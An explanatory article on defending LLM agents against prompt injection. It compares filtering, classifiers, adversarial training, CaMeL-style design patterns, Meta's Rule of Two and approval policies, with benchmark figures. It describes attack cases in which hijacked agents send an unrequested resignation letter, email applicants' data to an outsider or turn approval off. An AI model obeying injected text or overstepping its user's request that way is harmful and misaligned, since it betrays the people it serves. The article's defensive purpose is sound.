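Software can delete HTML comments, invisible characters and other hidden text before the model receives it. In the replay of the GitHub attacks, no model followed the injected instructions once the comments were removed, but all of those attacks were hidden in comments. This filtering would not have removed the instruction in the title of the Cline issue, because it was visible.

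The software has to delete the hidden words as well as the formatting around them, because models in the web study followed the hidden instructions more often when they received plain text. Deleting comments also creates a problem for projects that use them to direct their own agents.

A classifier, a separate model that reads incoming text or the agent's planned actions and blocks whatever looks like an attack, is also meant to catch visible instructions. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, compares several such classifiers on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks each. Without a classifier, 16 of the 64 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks when it was not under attack. One classifier reduced successful attacks to 4 but also reduced completed tasks to 13. With another, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks.

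A simple rule that looked for fixed text patterns stopped the attack in all 64 attacked tasks. This is limited evidence for the rule, because the test used only two attacks that never changed, which are easy to match. The agent also completed only 18 of the 64 tasks with the rule, compared with 42 without it.

How the agent responds to suspicious text also matters. According to *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026), agents completed 37.0% of their tasks under attack with AgentDojo's default defense, which refuses to continue when it finds something suspicious. With the paper's own method, which keeps the agent working, they completed 72.2%, but a few injections got through that a refusal would have blocked. Refusing also lets attackers interrupt the agent's work. If an email assistant stops at every suspicious message, anyone can block its owner's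 morning summary by sending such a message.

False alarms are a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a filter catches 90% of planted instructions and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate tickets. If one of the shop's 10,000 monthly tickets contains a planted instruction, the filter would probably catch it, but it would also flag about 100 legitimate tickets. An employee would have to read every flagged ticket, or about 100 customers wouldn't get an answer.

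### Training the model to resist

AI companies also train models to ignore injected instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company does this for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained another language model to attack the agent, rewarding that model when it succeeded. The attacking model proposes a text, a simulator shows how the agent would react, and the model revises the text before trying it for real. In one attack the model found, an email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

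OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks that had worked against it and released the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's reasoning, which the company doesn't disclose. Even so, OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Newer models have much lower attack success rates, but no published result contradicts that statement.

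Google combines training with other defenses in Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how the company collects attacks from its own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers and public reports. Google generates variants of each attack and uses them to retrain its classifiers, improve the instructions it gives its models, and train Gemini. Workspace also has fixed rules that require the user's confirmation, sanitize URLs and restrict which tools the agent can use in sequence. Google can change these rules immediately, without retraining a model.

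To test a defense, Google simulates attacks on Workspace with the defense on and off. Gavish reports that training lowered the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient, but gives no figures. The test attacks are also variants of ones Google already knew, which is a serious limitation because attackers who adapt to a specific defense have defeated many published defenses.

### Separating the reader from the actor

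A company can instead assume that the model will sometimes obey, and build the system so that obeying does little harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read outside text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to build such an agent:

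- **Action selector:** The model picks from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a customer a link to their last order, and never sees the results.
- **Plan, then execute:** The agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside text. If its owner asks it to email today's schedule to the boss, a planted calendar entry can change what the email says but can't add another recipient.
- **Map-reduce:** A separate model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice. A later step collects the answers.
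- **Dual LLM:** One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools. The planner handles the reader's results by name, without seeing them. Willison proposed this design in 2023.
- **Code, then execute:** The planner writes the whole plan as a computer program.
- **Context minimization:** The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer, so a request for a car quote can't also talk the model into a discount.

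Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is the best-known example of the fifth design. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and gives a sample program that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message about a meeting.

1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message. It never sees what people wrote in the channel.
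2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the channel's messages.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address. A planted instruction can make it return the attacker's address but can't add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, which allows or refuses the call.

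Security and usefulness conflict in the policy at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a policy that forbids direct messages to recipients whose addresses come from untrusted sources. It would stop a message to the attacker, but also the one to Bob, because his address comes from the same channel. The company has to decide in advance whether it can accept that.

### What CaMeL's protection costs

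CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in its original evaluation, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). Many companies would accept a loss of seven points. *SecureClaw* (2026) found a much larger loss when it ran CaMeL on the same benchmark alongside the paper's own system and Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy.

| System | Successful attacks, of 629 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 97 |
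|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |
| Progent | 24 | 59 |

CaMeL was the only system that stopped every attack, but it completed just 30% of the ordinary tasks. The gap between 77% and 30% is probably due as much to the test set-up as to CaMeL itself. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test, and they had an interest in their own system doing well. CaMeL also depends heavily on documentation, because its planner has to write code that handles a tool's output without seeing that output.

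*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tests CaMeL with and without its policies. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed. With them off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against one model. Two others succeeded because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, which gave the attacker control over the agent's actions again.

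In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when several CaMeL agents work together. In their example, a user asks the agents to message Julie on Slack with a summary of job applicants. One agent reads the database, which contains a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent passes the summary to a third agent that sends messages. The third agent treats everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so it obeys the planted instruction and also emails the applicants' data to an outsider. The ServiceNow demonstration exploited a similar kind of trust between agents.

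Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass instructions and data to one another separately. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents per task, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with it and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. But the 12.9% comes almost entirely from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). Without either defense, the rate was 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect only the attacks in the benchmark.

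These runs used no policies, yet almost every attack failed. The two tests probably used different kinds of attack, which would explain the 138 successes in the other one. Separating the planner from outside text prevents an attacker from adding a step, but a policy is still needed when the attacker only has to change the data in a step that is already planned.

On another benchmark, with 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. For those two models, the drop with Multi-CaMeL was less than one point larger. If this trend continues, better models will make the design more practical, because they are better at writing a plan that works without seeing the data first.

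Other 2026 successors to CaMeL try to reduce its drawbacks in different ways. CaMeLoT checks the program against a company's rules before anything runs, so the planner can repair an unsafe plan. TACIT, from *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), is about as useful as CaMeL but doesn't need a separate planner. *The LLMbda Calculus* proposes a system called RANDORI and reports that it achieves near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness.

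*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends the design to companies that cannot retrain their models, but all these results come from benchmarks and don't show how well it would work in production. Workspace, which many people use, applies a simpler restriction of this kind by limiting which tools can follow one another.

### The Rule of Two

Meta published a simpler rule in October 2025, inspired partly by Willison's three ingredients of data theft. An agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

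- **A:** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a job needs all three, either a person has to approve the agent's actions or the company needs another reliable check. Unlike Willison's test, the rule also covers harmful changes, such as a wrong refund.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives a spam message written to make it act against its owner. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders. The developer can remove B by not connecting it to a real mailbox, but then it is useful only for tests. To restrict C, the developer can let the assistant write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

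An agent can also change its properties partway through a session. For example, it can search the web without access to private data, then open internal files once the software has switched off its outside communication. That communication must stay off afterward, because the agent's input now contains both untrusted text from the web and private data.

The rule is easy to apply, but Meta illustrates it only with hypothetical agents and gives no test results. Its properties are also less clear-cut than they look. A developer might have thought Copilot lacked C because it could not send email, but EchoLeak sent data out through an image. Meta's advice for a travel assistant, which forbids visiting web addresses the agent has constructed itself, would have helped in that case. Meta also acknowledges that an agent that follows the rule can still give its user false information, which is all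 that the phishing emails Barracuda analyzed required.

### Narrower permissions and human approval

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't settle which actions the agent is authorized to take. In the Supabase demonstration, the database checked only the credential. A tool policy also checks the action itself, using ordinary software whose decision the model can't override.

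*Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that Progent's policies reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% in Progent's own evaluation. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. The share it completed under attack rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, presumably because the agent went back to its task when the policy blocked the attacker's action. The test used GPT-4o, an old model that is easy to fool. Fewer attacks would succeed against a newer model even without the policies, so the policies would prevent fewer. Somebody also has to write and update them.

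Human approval can cover actions that are too varied for a fixed policy. It works best when the person knows what the agent should be doing. Someone who has just dictated an email will probably notice a wrong recipient on screen, but may miss it if a voice assistant reads out the draft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even a careful reader can't see data hidden in invisible characters. They also expect users to struggle to review long series of commands, where an attacker can hide a harmful one.

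The joint guidance adds that the system's designers or operators should decide when an action needs approval, and that agents must not change their own privileges. This matters because in AgentForger the attacker simply asked the agent builder to turn approval off. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends using separate agents for reading and acting.

### Whether strict limits defeat the purpose

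Companies use agents to handle situations nobody planned for. An agent that has to write its whole plan in advance can't change course when a document contains something unexpected. One that needs approval for every action saves little work, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day soon stop reading them. Meta accepts part of this objection, noting that some background jobs don't fit its rule because asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

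Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that their designs deliberately stop an agent from doing arbitrary tasks. They believe an agent without such limits is unlikely to be reliably safe with current language models, so they want developers to look for narrower agents that are still useful. They argue that an email assistant's choice and order of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote, so a fixed plan barely limits the assistant. This argument is convincing for tasks like sending a schedule to the boss, but less so for research or programming, where what the agent reads often determines what it should do next.

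The risk that employees will approve requests out of habit is a strong objection to requiring approval for every action, but a weaker one to requiring it for a few important actions. If the shop's agent takes three actions per ticket, employees would have to approve 30,000 a month. At five seconds each, this would take about 42 hours, and five seconds isn't enough to check anything. If one ticket in ten leads to a refund and employees approve only refunds, they could spend two minutes on each of the 1,000 requests and need about 33 hours. They might not actually spend the two minutes, so approval shouldn't be the only safeguard.

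### The support-ticket agent, redesigned

The shop's agent has all three of Meta's properties, and CaMeL doesn't fit it well. CaMeL's planner trusts the user's request, but at a support desk the request itself comes from a stranger. A better solution is to limit each run to what that stranger is entitled to, which is how Hardy proposed to fix the confused deputy. The shop removes four permissions:

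| Permission removed | What the agent can still do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Look up any customer's order | See the orders of the account that filed the ticket, after the customer has signed in | Staff must answer people without an account, including most gift recipients |
| Issue refunds | Propose a refund for an employee to approve | About 33 hours of work a month |
| Reply to any address given in a ticket | Reply to the account's registered address | Customers who have lost that mailbox need help from staff |
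| Include links and images in replies | Write plain text | Customers have to find pages on the website themselves |

The agent can still write its own replies and explain how to descale a kettle. It still has all three of Meta's properties if they are read literally, but the only private data it can open belongs to the person who will receive the reply.

The original example gave 0.01 thefts of another customer's order details a month. The estimate for the redesign keeps the first four factors, including the 2% chance that the model obeys. It assumes that the software's account check is faulty in 1% of shops, where it lets the agent open any order, and works perfectly in the rest. The result is 10,000 × 1 × 0.0001 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 thefts a month. A thousand such shops would together suffer one theft every five months, instead of ten a month.

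The difference is greater for an attacker who sends many tickets to one shop. The table assumes, like one version of the earlier calculation, that half of all shops with the original agent allow the theft and the others never do. It also assumes that whether the model obeys one ticket is independent of whether it obeys the others.

| Agent | Chance of success with 200 tickets | With 2,000 tickets |
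|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 50% |
| Original, with a model ten times harder to fool | 16% | 49% |
| Redesigned, with the original model | 1% | 1% |

An attacker can still get past the better model by sending more tickets. After the redesign, extra tickets don't help, because the attack works only if the shop's account check is faulty. The 1% figure is invented. A shop can test its account check with ordinary software tests, but it can't test how the model responds to every possible wording.

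Refunds remain a weak point. A dishonest customer can get the agent to propose one by claiming that the kettle arrived broken, without planting any instruction. If an employee wrongly approves one in five such claims, someone who makes ten of them has an 89% chance of getting at least one refund (1 − 0.8^10). The shop's software should therefore accept only one refund claim per order and cap the refund at the price paid.
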